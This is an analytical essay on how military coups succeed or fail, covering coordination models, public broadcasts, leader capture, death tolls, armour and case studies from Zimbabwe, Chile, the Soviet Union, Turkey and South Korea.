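*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a preprint mainly about revolutions, summarizes the general result that, in global games, a sufficiently precise public signal makes a coordinated attack possible again. This effect is out of proportion to the information the signal contains, and the model that Baker and colleagues fitted to coups can show by how much. When the shared starting belief and each officer's private error both have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, the model has a single equilibrium, so the regime's actual strength determines whether it falls.

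Now suppose that everyone hears a report of the regime's strength that is off by a standard deviation of s. Precision is one over the variance, so the precision of what officers know in common rises from 1 to 1 + 1/s². The usual condition for a single equilibrium is

(public precision) × (standard deviation of private errors) ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

When the private errors have a standard deviation of 1, the condition fails once s drops below about 0.81. A broadcast only slightly more accurate than each officer's own judgement therefore allows two outcomes, one in which most officers join and one in which most stay out.

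If each officer instead received an equally accurate private report, with errors unrelated to anyone else's, the standard deviation of his private errors would fall from 1 to about 0.63. The left-hand side of the condition would also be 0.63, far below the limit, so there would still be only one outcome. The same amount of information therefore has opposite effects depending on whether officers hear it together.

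Under this result, a coordinated defection becomes possible but not certain. When either outcome could occur, officers look for a sign of which to expect, so what the broadcast says also matters. Orbach makes this point in his review of Singh. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 held a broadcaster but gained little from it.

### Zimbabwe, November 2017

On 6 November 2017 Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's 93-year-old president, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had strong support in the army. A week later General Constantino Chiwenga, the commander of the defence forces, told reporters that the military would step in if the purge of the ruling party went on. About 90 senior officers sat with him. Their presence was much harder to fake than the threat itself, which any angry general could have made. Each of them had taken a personal risk by attending, and every other officer in the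 country could now see that.

On 14 November people saw armoured vehicles on the roads towards Harare, the capital. For some hours, officers without inside knowledge could not be certain whether they were watching an exercise, a warning or a coup. That evening the ruling party accused Chiwenga of treasonable conduct, which made it harder for him to back down. Other officers could also tell from the accusation that he and Mugabe could not both stay in office.

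According to Choulis and colleagues, the convoys seized the state broadcaster and the airport and blocked the roads to the main government buildings. Before dawn on 15 November, Major General Sibusiso Moyo appeared on state television in uniform. He said this was not a military takeover, that Mugabe and his family were safe, and that the army was targeting criminals around the president. He also asked the other security services to cooperate and warned that the army would respond to any provocation.

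Moyo departed from the usual pattern by not saying that the government had fallen. His denial probably helped foreign governments and party officials, who could deal with the army without admitting that there had been a coup. For officers, the important facts were that a general was speaking on the state channel, that nobody had interrupted him, and that he could vouch for the president's safety.

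The signals over the next few days were mixed. Mugabe was under guard at home, but he appeared at a university graduation ceremony on 17 November, which could have suggested he was still in charge. Huge crowds marched in Harare on the 18th to demand his resignation, and soldiers let them through and posed for photographs with them. On the 19th the ruling party removed him as its leader. That evening he gave a televised speech with generals sitting beside him and, to general surprise, did not resign. By then it made little difference, because everyone knew his party had deserted him. Parliament began to impeach him on 21 November, and during the session the speaker read out his letter of resignation.

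The army made nearly all its gains that week by being in particular places and letting people see it there. Residents of Harare heard gunfire and explosions on the first night, and soldiers used force when they arrested some of Mugabe's allies, but no unit fought the army for the capital and no one shelled the presidential residence.

The case is weaker evidence for making a fact than it looks, because the commander of the armed forces led the operation and much of the senior officer corps had lined up behind him before the vehicles moved. The coordination problem Singh describes was already mostly solved. Seizing the broadcaster and blocking the roads confirmed a consensus among senior officers and spread news of it to the lower ranks. A few captains holding the same sites might have persuaded nobody.

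### Capturing the leader

Leader capture, in which the plotters detain the sitting leader during the attempt, has better statistical support as a factor in coup success than the seizure of any building. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, compiled new data on what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that capture significantly increased the likelihood of success. He reports that presidential guards that serve as a counterweight to the army had the opposite effect. Such guards are a form of counterbalancing, which means keeping armed forces outside the regular military's command so that they can resist a coup.

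In Mali in August 2020, soldiers mutinied at a base outside the capital, Bamako, and detained President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta the same day. Around midnight he appeared on state television in a surgical mask and resigned, saying that he wanted no blood shed to keep him in power. After that, any officer who had considered defending him would no longer have been defending a sitting president.

In South Vietnam in November 1960, paratroopers surrounded the palace of President Ngo Dinh Diem but did not capture him. His guard held out, and the rebels stopped to negotiate. Diem promised reforms and stalled while loyal commanders brought troops to Saigon, and the revolt collapsed the next day. The rebels had shown that some elite units had defected, and for several hours they seemed to be winning. But Diem was still free and able to give orders, so officers elsewhere could side with him.

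The two cases differ in other ways. Keïta had faced months of mass protest, and his army was losing a war against insurgents. Diem had commanders within reach who were willing to fight for him. The paratroopers would certainly have had a better chance if they had caught Diem in the first hour, but those commanders might still have marched on Saigon.

Capturing a leader may help plotters partly because a detained leader cannot organize his defence. If this were the only reason, a leader held in secret would be as useful to them as one shown on television, and a captive with a telephone would be a serious problem. Diem's survival in 1960 fits this explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev's detention in August 1991 fits it less well, because the plotters cut him off completely at his holiday home in Crimea and still lost.

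Niger's coup of July 2023 is even harder to explain this way. The presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum at his home, but he never resigned, and he could still call for help by telephoning foreign leaders and posting messages online. The coup succeeded anyway. The army's high command sided with the guard the next day, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces. Ghanaian officers described nearly the same motive to Singh, although would-be rescuers also have a more practical reason to hesitate when a president is captive, because an attack might kill him.

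Capturing a leader probably works mainly by showing others who has the upper hand and making them afraid to resist. The loss of command probably matters most when loyal troops are close and waiting for orders. A leader's resignation is an especially strong public signal because it comes from the person who least wants to send it. Everyone watching Keïta knew he was speaking under guard, but this didn't weaken the signal because it reminded them who held him.

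Niger also shows the limits of relying on guards for protection. The same general, Abdourahamane Tchiani, had protected the presidential residence against a coup attempt in 2021. According to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), Bazoum had since cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700, and several reports said that he planned to force Tchiani into retirement within days. Bazoum's home was inside the guard's base. A guard makes it harder for others to capture a leader, but not for the guard itself, so a finding that guards help leaders on average offers little reassurance to a leader who has fallen out with his guard.

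It is harder to tell whether capturing the leader causes success at all. Plotters with wide support should find it easier to reach him, and they would also be more likely to win if they missed him. Suppose half of all attempts have wide support and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are isolated and succeed 20% of the time. Suppose also that plotters catch the leader in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, and that catching him makes no difference to the outcome. Attempts that caught the leader would still succeed 67% of the time, and the others only 36%.

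The timing of a leader's capture can also mislead. Diem lost power to another coup in November 1963. He slipped out of the palace during the fighting and surrendered the next morning, after the palace had fallen, and officers then killed him. In a dataset this may look like a capture followed by success, but the coup had nearly won before he surrendered.

The whole association is probably not an illusion of this kind. In both Mali and Niger, most of the army committed itself only after the president had been captured. A cleaner test would compare attempts in which chance decided whether the leader was caught, perhaps because he had changed his travel plans that day. There may be too few of these to settle the matter.

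### When there is no single radio station

Most of Singh's cases come from a time when a country had only one radio station that mattered. Luttwak assumed the same in his handbook, first published in the 1960s. In the preface to a later edition, *Coup d'État* (2016), he writes that plotters can no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station". Even very small countries may now have a dozen stations, but he thinks the more important reason is that broadcasting of any kind matters less than it once did.

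He is surely right about denial, because soldiers who occupy one studio cannot silence a president who has a phone and a potential audience of several million. More generally, in Edmond's model, misleading the public becomes harder and regimes become easier to overthrow when people have more sources of information and manipulating those sources takes more resources as their number grows. The exception is when control has strong economies of scale, as it might if one ministry could shut down every network. The manipulator in the model is the government, but plotters who want to control the news face the same difficulty and usually start with fewer resources.

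It's less clear that social media can replace the broadcaster as a public signal. *Crisis without Collapse* argues that personalized feeds destroy the shared audience that broadcasting and public squares used to create. If so, a video may reach every officer in the army, but none of them can be sure that the others saw it, or saw it in time. The preprint presents this as a theory about popular revolt and doesn't test it on coups.

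In 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó released an online video calling on the armed forces to abandon President Nicolás Maduro. A few soldiers stood behind him, but the high command stayed with Maduro. A video like this can show that some soldiers have defected, but plotters can film it without holding anything the government would have fought to keep, so it is weaker evidence of strength than an hour on state television. Convincing forgeries would make such videos even weaker evidence.

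Plotters still seem to think the national broadcaster matters, since they keep going there. Soldiers used it to announce that they had taken power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, and in Benin that December, where the coup failed. The state broadcaster has a smaller share of the audience than it once did, but people still turn to it when they hear that something has happened in the capital, and they know that others are doing the same.

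Phones may matter more for what officers can find out privately. An officer can now ask a friend in another garrison what he sees and get a photograph back, so plotters have less time to make a bluff work. But phones also spread rumours and old footage, and nobody seems to have measured whether officers in recent coups were better informed than their predecessors or only received more messages.

Open media also help the government by letting civilians respond. Boleslavsky and colleagues compare the 1964 removal of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, which the public learned about only afterwards, with the 1991 coup attempt, when partly free media allowed protests to start the same evening. In their model, citizens who learn of a coup decide whether to protest for the old ruler. They care whether he was good or bad, and each prefers to stay at home unless enough others will turn out.

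When citizens have nearly the same costs of protesting, the ruler returns if those costs are below

(1 − θ) × δ × (how good citizens expect him to be),

where θ is the share of citizens who must protest to reverse the coup, and δ measures how much extra satisfaction people get from having taken part in a success. Suppose that θ is one half, that δ times the value of a good ruler is 0.8, that a bad ruler is as harmful as a good one is valuable, and that costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A ruler whom everyone knows to be good then has a 40% chance of returning. If citizens are only 75% sure of him, his chance is 20%, and if they think he is as likely to be bad as good, it is zero.

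A ruler with a poor reputation may therefore want a fairly free press. If citizens give him only a 40% chance of being good and hear nothing more, no one will turn out to support him and a coup is sure to succeed. An honest press would sometimes report that he is good. After such a report, a coup would succeed only 60% of the time, so an officer who valued his present job at 70% of what he could gain by taking power would not attempt one. But the same press will sometimes report that he is bad, which encourages both coups and protests.

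In the model, officers can also bluff without announcing anything false. Officers close to a ruler know more about him than the public does, so when they remove him, citizens suspect that he deserved it. If the coup alone lowers their confidence in him from 75% to 50%, his chance of returning falls from 20% to zero. In equilibrium, officers sometimes exploit this suspicion by removing a good ruler. The bluff works best for insiders, because people have some reason to trust their judgement of the ruler, and it gives them an advantage over junior officers that doesn't depend on how many troops either group commands.

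## How often coups are bloody and what the threat of force does

The coordination account predicts little bloodshed. Rabinowitz, writing in The Strategy Bridge, treats it as a truism that coups are rarely bloody, but the available count of deaths supports a weaker claim.

### How many attempts kill anyone

In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) assembled new data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. She reports that just under half of all attempts involve at least one death, so deadly attempts are not rare.

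Most of the deadly attempts were probably small, though. Datasets of armed conflicts usually leave out events with fewer than 25 battle deaths, and Powell and Thyne found only 38 coups in one such dataset, about 8% of the attempts on their own list. The true share with at least 25 battle deaths may be higher, since a conflict dataset can miss a coup for other reasons. But nearly half of all attempts were deadly, and the gap between that share and 8% suggests that many deadly attempts killed fewer than 25 people.

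De Bruin counts 377 attempts, but Albrecht and colleagues list 477 military attempts for the same years. The difference may come from definitions, or from attempts for which nobody recorded a usable death toll. Assuming 185 of De Bruin's attempts were deadly, the deadly share of all 477 would be 39% if the other hundred were all bloodless and 60% if they all killed someone. Neither extreme is likely, but "about half" could be off by several percentage points in either direction.

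How bloody coups appear also depends on which deaths are counted. *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2016) includes everyone killed during a coup or as a direct result of it, as well as ousted leaders and plotters who were executed. In Liberia in April 1980, soldiers killed President William Tolbert in his residence, and ten days later a firing squad shot 13 of his senior officials on a beach. Under that rule, all of these deaths count toward the coup's toll, although the executions did not help it succeed. Marshall and Marshall enter 999 where reports give no toll, so anyone who averages the column without removing those entries will count each one as 999 deaths.

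Deaths are only a rough guide to weapon release. Soldiers sometimes fire into the air or miss, so more coup attempts must involve shooting than deaths. A death toll also doesn't show who fired. If loyal guards killed three attackers at a palace gate and the attackers never fired back, the attempt would count as deadly, even though locking the attackers' weapons would not have prevented any of the deaths.

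### Which attempts turn violent

De Bruin finds less violence in coups against military regimes than in coups against civilian dictatorships. She thinks military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and care more about the harm that suppressing it would do to the army. They also tend to fare better than other autocrats after losing power, so they have less reason to fight to keep it. General Yakubu Gowon of Nigeria was at a summit in Uganda when fellow officers removed him in July 1975. He publicly accepted his removal, wished the new government well, and went to study political science at a British university.

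Coups by senior officers also involve less bloodshed than those by junior officers and enlisted men. In Liberia in 1980, a master sergeant led the coup and the president was a civilian, so both risk factors were present. But coups against rulers who counterbalance their militaries with rival armed forces are no more violent than others, which is surprising if violence simply depends on how many such forces are in the capital.

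The regime finding suggests that much of the bloodshed depends on whether the ruler resists, as well as on how aggressive the plotters are. The finding about rank fits Singh's theory well, since a general who bluffs convincingly meets less resistance and so kills fewer people. It also fits Capozza's argument that comfortable generals wait for easy opportunities, which would make their coups less violent even if nobody believed their claims.

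### Whether bloody attempts fail more often

There seem to be no widely available published figures that separate the deadly coup attempts in De Bruin's data into successes and failures, so the comparison has to be indirect. Coup attempts by senior officers are less bloody, and those by political insiders, many of them senior, succeed far more often. Successful attempts are therefore probably less deadly than failed ones.

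A lower success rate among deadly coups would not show that shooting hurts a coup's chances. Among the 477 attempts that Albrecht and colleagues sorted, elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. Suppose, for illustration, that 35% of the elite officers' attempts and 58% of the combat officers' attempts were deadly, or just under half overall, and that deaths made no difference to the outcome within each group. Deadly attempts would still succeed only 43% of the time, against 53% for bloodless ones, because combat officers made a larger share of the deadly attempts than of the bloodless ones.

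Failure could also cause bloodshed rather than result from it. An attempt that succeeds in the first hour leaves little time for anyone to die, while plotters whose bluff has failed may start shooting because they have no other options left. And a count like Marshall and Marshall's includes the executions of captured plotters in the death toll of failed attempts. A fair test would require data on when the shooting started and what officers elsewhere believed at that moment, and no coup dataset records both.

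### Why soldiers avoid shooting at soldiers

Plotters and the government both need the rest of the army to accept them, so each side hurts its own cause when it kills soldiers who might have joined it or stayed neutral. In *Coups, protests, and violence*, De Bruin explains that even officers who support a coup may fear what fighting inside the army would do to its cohesion and morale. She cites Alfred Stepan, a scholar of the Brazilian military, who found that the need to avoid bloodshed was a recurrent theme of coups in Brazil. Singh's Ghanaian officers said much the same.

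An officer who has stayed out of a coup may have trained with men on both sides. If one side kills some of them, he may join the other out of anger, or because he now expects a civil war and wants to be with people he trusts. His own soldiers may also refuse an order to fire, and a commander who gives an order that nobody obeys has lost more than he would have by keeping quiet. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, whom Choulis and colleagues cite, regards a civil war within the armed forces as the worst outcome for the military as an institution.

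Shooting can also undermine the plotters' claim that they have already won. Choulis and colleagues point out that if rebels have to kill people to get through a defensive line, other officers are likely to take this as a sign of weakness. Plotters with the whole army behind them would not need to fight their way into a ministry.

The two-officer game from Singh's theory shows how much the fear of a split can matter. Agreement is still worth 2 points to the officer who prefers the chosen side and 1 to the other, but a split now costs each of them c points because their units would fight. Suppose that the officer who prefers the coup has to decide whether to start one. If he does nothing, both stay loyal and he gets 1 point. If he starts and his colleague joins with probability p, he can expect

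2p − c(1 − p),

which is at least 1 when p is at least (1 + c)/(2 + c). If someone else has already started the coup, the officer who prefers it should join when he puts the chance that his colleague will back it at (1 + c)/(3 + 2c) or more. The officer who prefers the government should join at (2 + c)/(3 + 2c) or more.

| Cost of a split, c | Confidence needed to start a coup | Needed to join, if he prefers the coup | Needed to join, if he prefers the government |
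|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 92% | 48% | 52% |

Officers become much more reluctant to start a coup as a split in the army becomes more destructive. Once a coup has started, their own politics matter less, and both types of officer want to be on the same side as their colleague. Expectations about what the colleague will do therefore matter more in a more destructive army, even if nobody fires a shot. The game's numbers are made up, and it leaves out officers who expect to be executed whatever they do, who have little to lose from a split and may well shoot.

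### What changes once the plotters have won

This restraint depends on the fight being inside the army. De Bruin explains that once senior officers have accepted the coup, the contest is usually between the new regime and its opponents outside the military. Shooting those opponents does less harm to military cohesion than shooting fellow soldiers. New rulers also have little time to consolidate power and deter the next challenger.

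De Bruin's example is Bolivia in November 2019, where President Evo Morales resigned after public pressure from the military. People still argue about whether to call it a coup, and she thinks it has many of the hallmarks. Nobody used force to remove him. Within days, however, security forces fired on his supporters outside Cochabamba, and the new president, Jeanine Áñez, signed a decree shielding soldiers and police from prosecution for acts they committed to maintain order.

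In Guinea the delay was longer. Captain Moussa Dadis Camara took power in December 2008, the day after the president died, and some citizens welcomed him. In September 2009, security forces killed more than 150 people at an opposition rally. A dataset that only covers deaths up to the coup's success would exclude these.

Pfaff and Bjørnskov (2021), in *Differences matter*, examined coups from 1960 to 2010 and respect for physical integrity rights, which protect people from abuses such as torture, political killing and disappearance. They found that respect for these rights falls when a non-democratic regime deposes a democratic one. The effect fades with time, which fits the idea of a short period of consolidation.

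They also found that in the year after a successful coup, civilian-led regimes are more repressive than military ones. De Bruin's account doesn't obviously predict this. Perhaps civilians who owe their position to a coup feel less secure than generals do, or perhaps they worry less about how repression affects the army.

In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov studied Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 and found that coups tend to increase repression, especially when the ousted government was left-wing. They argue that left-wing governments often have the support of organizations that can mobilize many people, which gives new rulers more to fear. It is hard to rule out that coups against left-wing governments happened in more polarized countries, where violence would have risen anyway.

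The amount of shooting during a coup is a poor guide to how much its leaders will rely on firearms afterward. They may take a capital while hardly firing a shot and then need soldiers who will fire on a crowd the next week.

### Being able to fire

A coup may be bloodless because guns played no part in the outcome, or because fear of them kept anyone from resisting.

Suppose a guard commander finds rebel troops outside his gate. He would gain 1 point by resisting if they hold their fire and lose 4 if they shoot, so he should resist only if he thinks the chance they will shoot is below 20%. If he puts it at 30%, he opens the gate, and the coup goes into the datasets as bloodless. If he puts it at 10%, he refuses, and the rebels have to fire or go home. Anything that visibly lowered that chance, such as a lock he knew was on their weapons, could change his decision even if no one fired in either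 case.

The commander might also have opened the gate because he had heard on the radio that the army had changed sides, in which case he would have given in even to unarmed men. An observer could not distinguish this from a surrender to the threat of force, and the commander himself may not know which reason moved him. Most commanders in this position probably have both in mind, since a rumour that the army has defected also implies that the army may soon be shooting at them.

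The share of coups without deaths shows that plotters often don't need to fire, but it can't settle how much coups depend on weapons. A bank robber who never pulls the trigger has still carried out an armed robbery, and the cashier would probably have behaved differently if the robber had been unarmed. Marshall and Marshall define a coup as a "forceful seizure" of executive authority and record the number of deaths separately, so a seizure can count as forceful without killing anybody.

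### Heavier weapons and fewer attempts

Choulis and colleagues found fewer coup attempts in armies with more armour, the opposite of what we would expect if only the ability to shoot mattered.

The study measured mechanization as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers, using an annual survey of the world's armed forces. It counted vehicles in odd-numbered years, filled in the even years by averaging, and took logarithms so that a few very heavily equipped armies would not dominate the results. The data cover 6,153 country-years from 1979 to 2019, 155 (2.5%) of which had at least one coup attempt.

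In an army with no armoured vehicles, the estimated chance of a coup attempt is about 3.5% a year. It falls to 1.8% at the 75th percentile of mechanization, or about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, and to about 0.6% at the maximum. That is a large difference for such a rare event, and Choulis and colleagues say it compares well with the effects of other known influences, such as regime type.

Mechanization is much less useful for forecasting. Adding it to the model raises the average score from 0.817 to 0.822, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In three of the ten test runs, the forecasts were better without it.

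Choulis and colleagues' main explanation is that a split between armoured units is destructive. In Afghanistan in 1990, General Shahnawaz Tanai's tank brigade fought the armoured units of a police force in the middle of Kabul. In the two-officer game, heavier weapons raise c, which quickly raises the confidence an officer needs before he starts a coup.

They give two further reasons. Armoured units are usually based outside the capital and are hard to move unnoticed, so plotters who use them lose the element of surprise. Officers also tend to know how many vehicles each unit has, which makes it harder for plotters to bluff them about which side is stronger.

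The rival explanation, that generals with good equipment have less to complain about, is more plausible than Choulis and colleagues suggest. They hold military spending constant and find that the effect remains. But if two armies have the same budget and one has more tanks, its officers may still be happier, because many officers value having tanks. The measure is also a national average, so it is the same whether a president gives all the armour to his most loyal brigade or spreads it around, even though the two armies would be very different. No data exist on which units hold the vehicles or how near they are to the palace.

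The finding is about whether anyone attempts a coup. When Choulis and colleagues modelled attempts and outcomes together, they found no effect of mechanization on success. That fits poorly with the idea that coups are simply battles, which plotters with more tanks should win more often. But the test is imperfect because the government usually has tanks too, and a national average doesn't show which side had more on the day. With only 155 country-years, the analysis could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

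This is also a puzzle for the coordination account. If heavier weapons make officers wait until they are more confident, the attempts that go ahead should succeed more often, but no such effect appears. The joint model may have removed it, since the model is meant to correct for this selection. Or armour may create difficulties that cancel it out. Choulis and colleagues favour an explanation like the second, because armoured coups often end in a standoff that both sides want to calm down, and the rebels then surrender or withdraw.

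### Chile, 1973

Tanks fired on La Moneda, the presidential palace in Santiago, twice in 1973. The first time, on 29 June, Lieutenant Colonel Roberto Souper led an armoured regiment into the city centre against the socialist president, Salvador Allende. No other unit joined him. The army commander, General Carlos Prats, walked up to the tanks and ordered the crews to surrender. The revolt was over within hours, but more than 20 people died.

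Prats resigned in August after he lost the support of his fellow generals, and Augusto Pinochet replaced him. On 11 September the army and air force commanders, and officers who had just taken control of the navy and the national police, moved against Allende. The navy held the port of Valparaíso by early morning. The junta demanded Allende's resignation over the radio, and the police guarding the palace withdrew. Air force planes attacked the transmitters of stations that supported Allende, but one stayed on the air long enough for him to give a farewell speech.

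According to Choulis and colleagues, tanks shelled La Moneda after Allende refused to surrender and his personal guard opened fire on the rebels. Around midday, jets hit the building with rockets and set it on fire. Soldiers entered in the early afternoon, and Allende died inside. A forensic investigation in 2011 confirmed that he had shot himself.

The firing probably did not decide who would govern Chile. By the time the jets arrived, the leaders of all the armed services were on one side, the palace police had left, and no regiment was coming to rescue the president. A few dozen defenders with light weapons could not have held out for long against a siege. The June attack supports this, because Souper also used tanks and lost in a morning. The difference in September was who commanded the army and what other officers would do. The air force also joined in, but it could do so only because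 its commander was in the plot.

Still, there is a reasonable case that attacking at once helped the junta. Allende was free for several hours and could still talk to the country. His supporters were strong in the factories around Santiago, and some officers had doubts about the coup. A siege of two or three days would have given all of them time to act and made the junta look less united than it claimed to be. South Vietnam's president survived a coup attempt in 1960 by stalling in this way.

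The rockets were also a signal. Anyone in central Santiago could see the palace burning, and every officer who heard about it knew that the air force had attacked an elected president and could not go back. An air strike on the palace is much harder to dismiss as a bluff than an announcement that the plotters will stop at nothing. Firing and signaling therefore overlap, and a lock that prevented the firing would also have prevented that signal.

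The worst of the violence in Chile came in the first months after the junta took power. Official commissions later attributed more than 3,000 deaths and disappearances to the state under Pinochet. Parties, unions and neighbourhood organizations had backed Allende's government, and Aaskoven and Bjørnskov argue that new rulers have most reason to fear supporters of this kind.

Chile is one case, and a historian who gives more weight to the factories could reasonably disagree about the siege. But if firing was not clearly decisive even when tanks and jets attacked the president's office, it will be hard to show that it decided many of the smaller clashes in De Bruin's data. It is just as hard to show that plotters could have succeeded without weapons, because armed men backed nearly every recorded coup attempt, including most of the bloodless ones, and there is no good set of attempts by plotters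 everyone knew could not shoot.

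## Why some attempts held key positions and still failed

Positions and announcements do not decide coups by themselves. Plotters in the Soviet Union, Turkey and Benin held sites such as the state broadcaster or the main streets of the capital and still lost within three days. In South Korea, a president who already commanded the army lost in one night.

A coup attempt that holds key positions can still fail if someone sends a rival public signal, soldiers refuse orders or carry them out slowly, or units outside the plot fight back. These causes often occur together and can trigger one another, so the order of events matters.

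| Attempt | What the plotters held | What they did not hold | Deaths | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Central television, Moscow's main streets, Gorbachev | Yeltsin, the Russian parliament | 3 civilians in Moscow | 3 days |
| Turkey, July 2016 | The public broadcaster, two bridges, the chief of the general staff | Erdoğan, most other channels, the police | About 250, plus a few dozen plotters | About 13 hours |
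| South Korea, December 2024 | The presidency, the army command, a cordon around parliament | Parliament's chamber | None | About 6 hours |
| Benin, December 2025 | State television, for a few hours | The president | Several | Less than a day |

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

On the morning of 19 August, a committee that included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. Tanks drove into Moscow, and the committee controlled central television. The high command supported the attempt but was probably less united than it looked. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, later said he had urged the defence minister to pull the troops out.

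The plotters had not arrested Yeltsin. Around midday he climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the takeover illegal. The plotters held the transmitters and supposedly controlled the main evening news, but the programme showed him on the tank, so they unintentionally broadcast their rival's best signal. Viewers across the country also saw the plotters' press conference, at which the vice-president's hands shook.

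Yeltsin's side also exaggerated the desertions and, according to Orbach, portrayed the plotters as decrepit old generals. Only a few of the armoured vehicles in Moscow had visibly changed sides, so Yeltsin was making a fact of his own from a much weaker military position.

The committee planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August. Three young men died that night when a crowd tried to block a column of armoured vehicles nearby, and the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city the next day. Officers of Alpha, a KGB special unit assigned to the assault, later said they had been unwilling to carry it out, though any officer had good reason to say so once the committee had fallen. The committee never ordered them to attack, because Yeltsin's side had already convinced it that they would disobey.

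### Turkey, July 2016

According to Esen and Gumuscu's *Turkey* (2017), the attempt began at about 10 p.m. on Friday 15 July, when jets flew over Ankara and tanks stopped traffic on the bridges between the European and Asian sides of Istanbul. The plotters' targets included the general staff headquarters, a police special-forces base, Istanbul's main airport and the public broadcaster, TRT. They captured the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, but he refused to endorse the coup. MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016) reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his ministers learned of the plot when ordinary citizens did, and could not reach Akar or the head of intelligence.

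Soon after midnight, a TRT presenter read out the plotters' statement that the armed forces had taken control. Within about half an hour, Erdoğan appeared by video call on CNN Türk, a private channel, whose presenter held the phone up to the camera. He asked people to go out into the streets, and mosques repeated the appeal over their loudspeakers.

The army's commander in Istanbul and the head of the navy also denounced the attempt. Their statements probably mattered more to undecided officers than Erdoğan's did, because a president under attack will always say he is still in charge, while a commander who publicly condemns a coup gives up the chance to join it later.

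War on the Rocks' *Turkey and the Case of the Magical Vanishing Coup* describes a tiny force of confused and uncommitted troops. The general staff later counted 8,651 participants, about 1.5% of the armed forces. Many of the soldiers on the streets barely understood what they were part of, and some of the young conscripts surrendered quickly.

In Turkey's July 2016 coup attempt, the plotters shot at their own comrades, killed unarmed civilians and bombed the parliament, the police headquarters and the intelligence agency, according to Gursoy, a political scientist who studies the Turkish military. They still surrendered within about 13 hours. Kinney, in *Civilian Actors in the Turkish Military Drama of July 2016*, adds that loyal police officers fought back and that helicopters fired on crowds. About 250 civilians, police officers and loyal soldiers died, along with a few dozen people on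 the plotters' side.

Esen and Gumuscu attribute the coup's failure to the ruling party's resources, its control of conventional and social media, and its ability to mobilize supporters. Media control can't fully explain the failure, because Erdoğan made his appeal on a channel whose owner he had often quarrelled with. MERIP and War on the Rocks instead blame the plotters' incompetence. Plenty of evidence supports this view, but it also reflects some hindsight, since observers rarely call successful plotters incompetent.

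The armed resistance is harder to explain away. The plotters attacked the police special-forces base at the start, so they evidently expected those officers to fight no matter what TRT announced.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt was a self-coup, so he started with positions that other plotters have to seize. He was commander-in-chief and could go on television whenever he liked. Late on 3 December he declared martial law in a televised address and, according to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*, ordered troops to shut down parliament. Under the constitution, he had to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly demanded it, so the position he most needed was the assembly's chamber.

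Lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal Yoon's martial law decree, according to Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). About 190 were in the chamber at around 1 a.m., and all voted in favour. If the troops had kept 40 more outside, the assembly would have been one vote short of the majority it needed.

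The assembly's vote against martial law was a rival public signal with legal force. Opposition politicians had already used live online video to call citizens to the assembly, and anyone could watch the result. After the vote, an officer who kept enforcing martial law could no longer think the order was probably lawful. The cabinet lifted martial law before dawn, and nobody died.

Some soldiers had begun to stall before the vote. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his superior ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building, and that he told the troops following him not to cross a bridge on the way. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police. Officers under investigation had an obvious interest in saying they had stalled,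 but the court accepted their general account, and the absence of deaths is consistent with it.

Stalling was also much safer than open refusal. If Yoon had won, Cho could have described the halt at the bridge as caution. A soldier who stalls can put off choosing a side for an hour or two, and Yoon had only about two and a half hours between his announcement and the vote. Machines sent in place of soldiers who might refuse would presumably not have stalled.

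Courts have since treated the night as an insurrection, though the main case is still under appeal. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison. It found that he had illegally used troops and police to take over the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable period", according to Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*. Yoon maintains that the decree was a lawful use of his powers, and prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty. The court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

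The Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in July 2026, making it final. Yoon received it for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest.

In a third case, the Seoul High Court cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) describes the offence as sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response and create a pretext for martial law. Former defence minister Kim Yong-hyun got the same reduction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). If the North had struck back, every officer would have known of a plausible reason for martial law and known that his colleagues did too, so they might have carried out Yoon's orders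 with less delay.

The cases against his ministers show that much of a self-coup is administrative. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) lists sentences of 15 years for the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and 30 for Kim. In October 2026 the High Court cut the sentence of the former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, from the 25 years imposed by a lower court to nine. According to The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years over martial law* (2026), the court found that Park had the official in charge of exit bans called in to work and asked how much room the prisons had. Neither order involved a weapon, but the court held that by giving them he played a key role in an insurrection.

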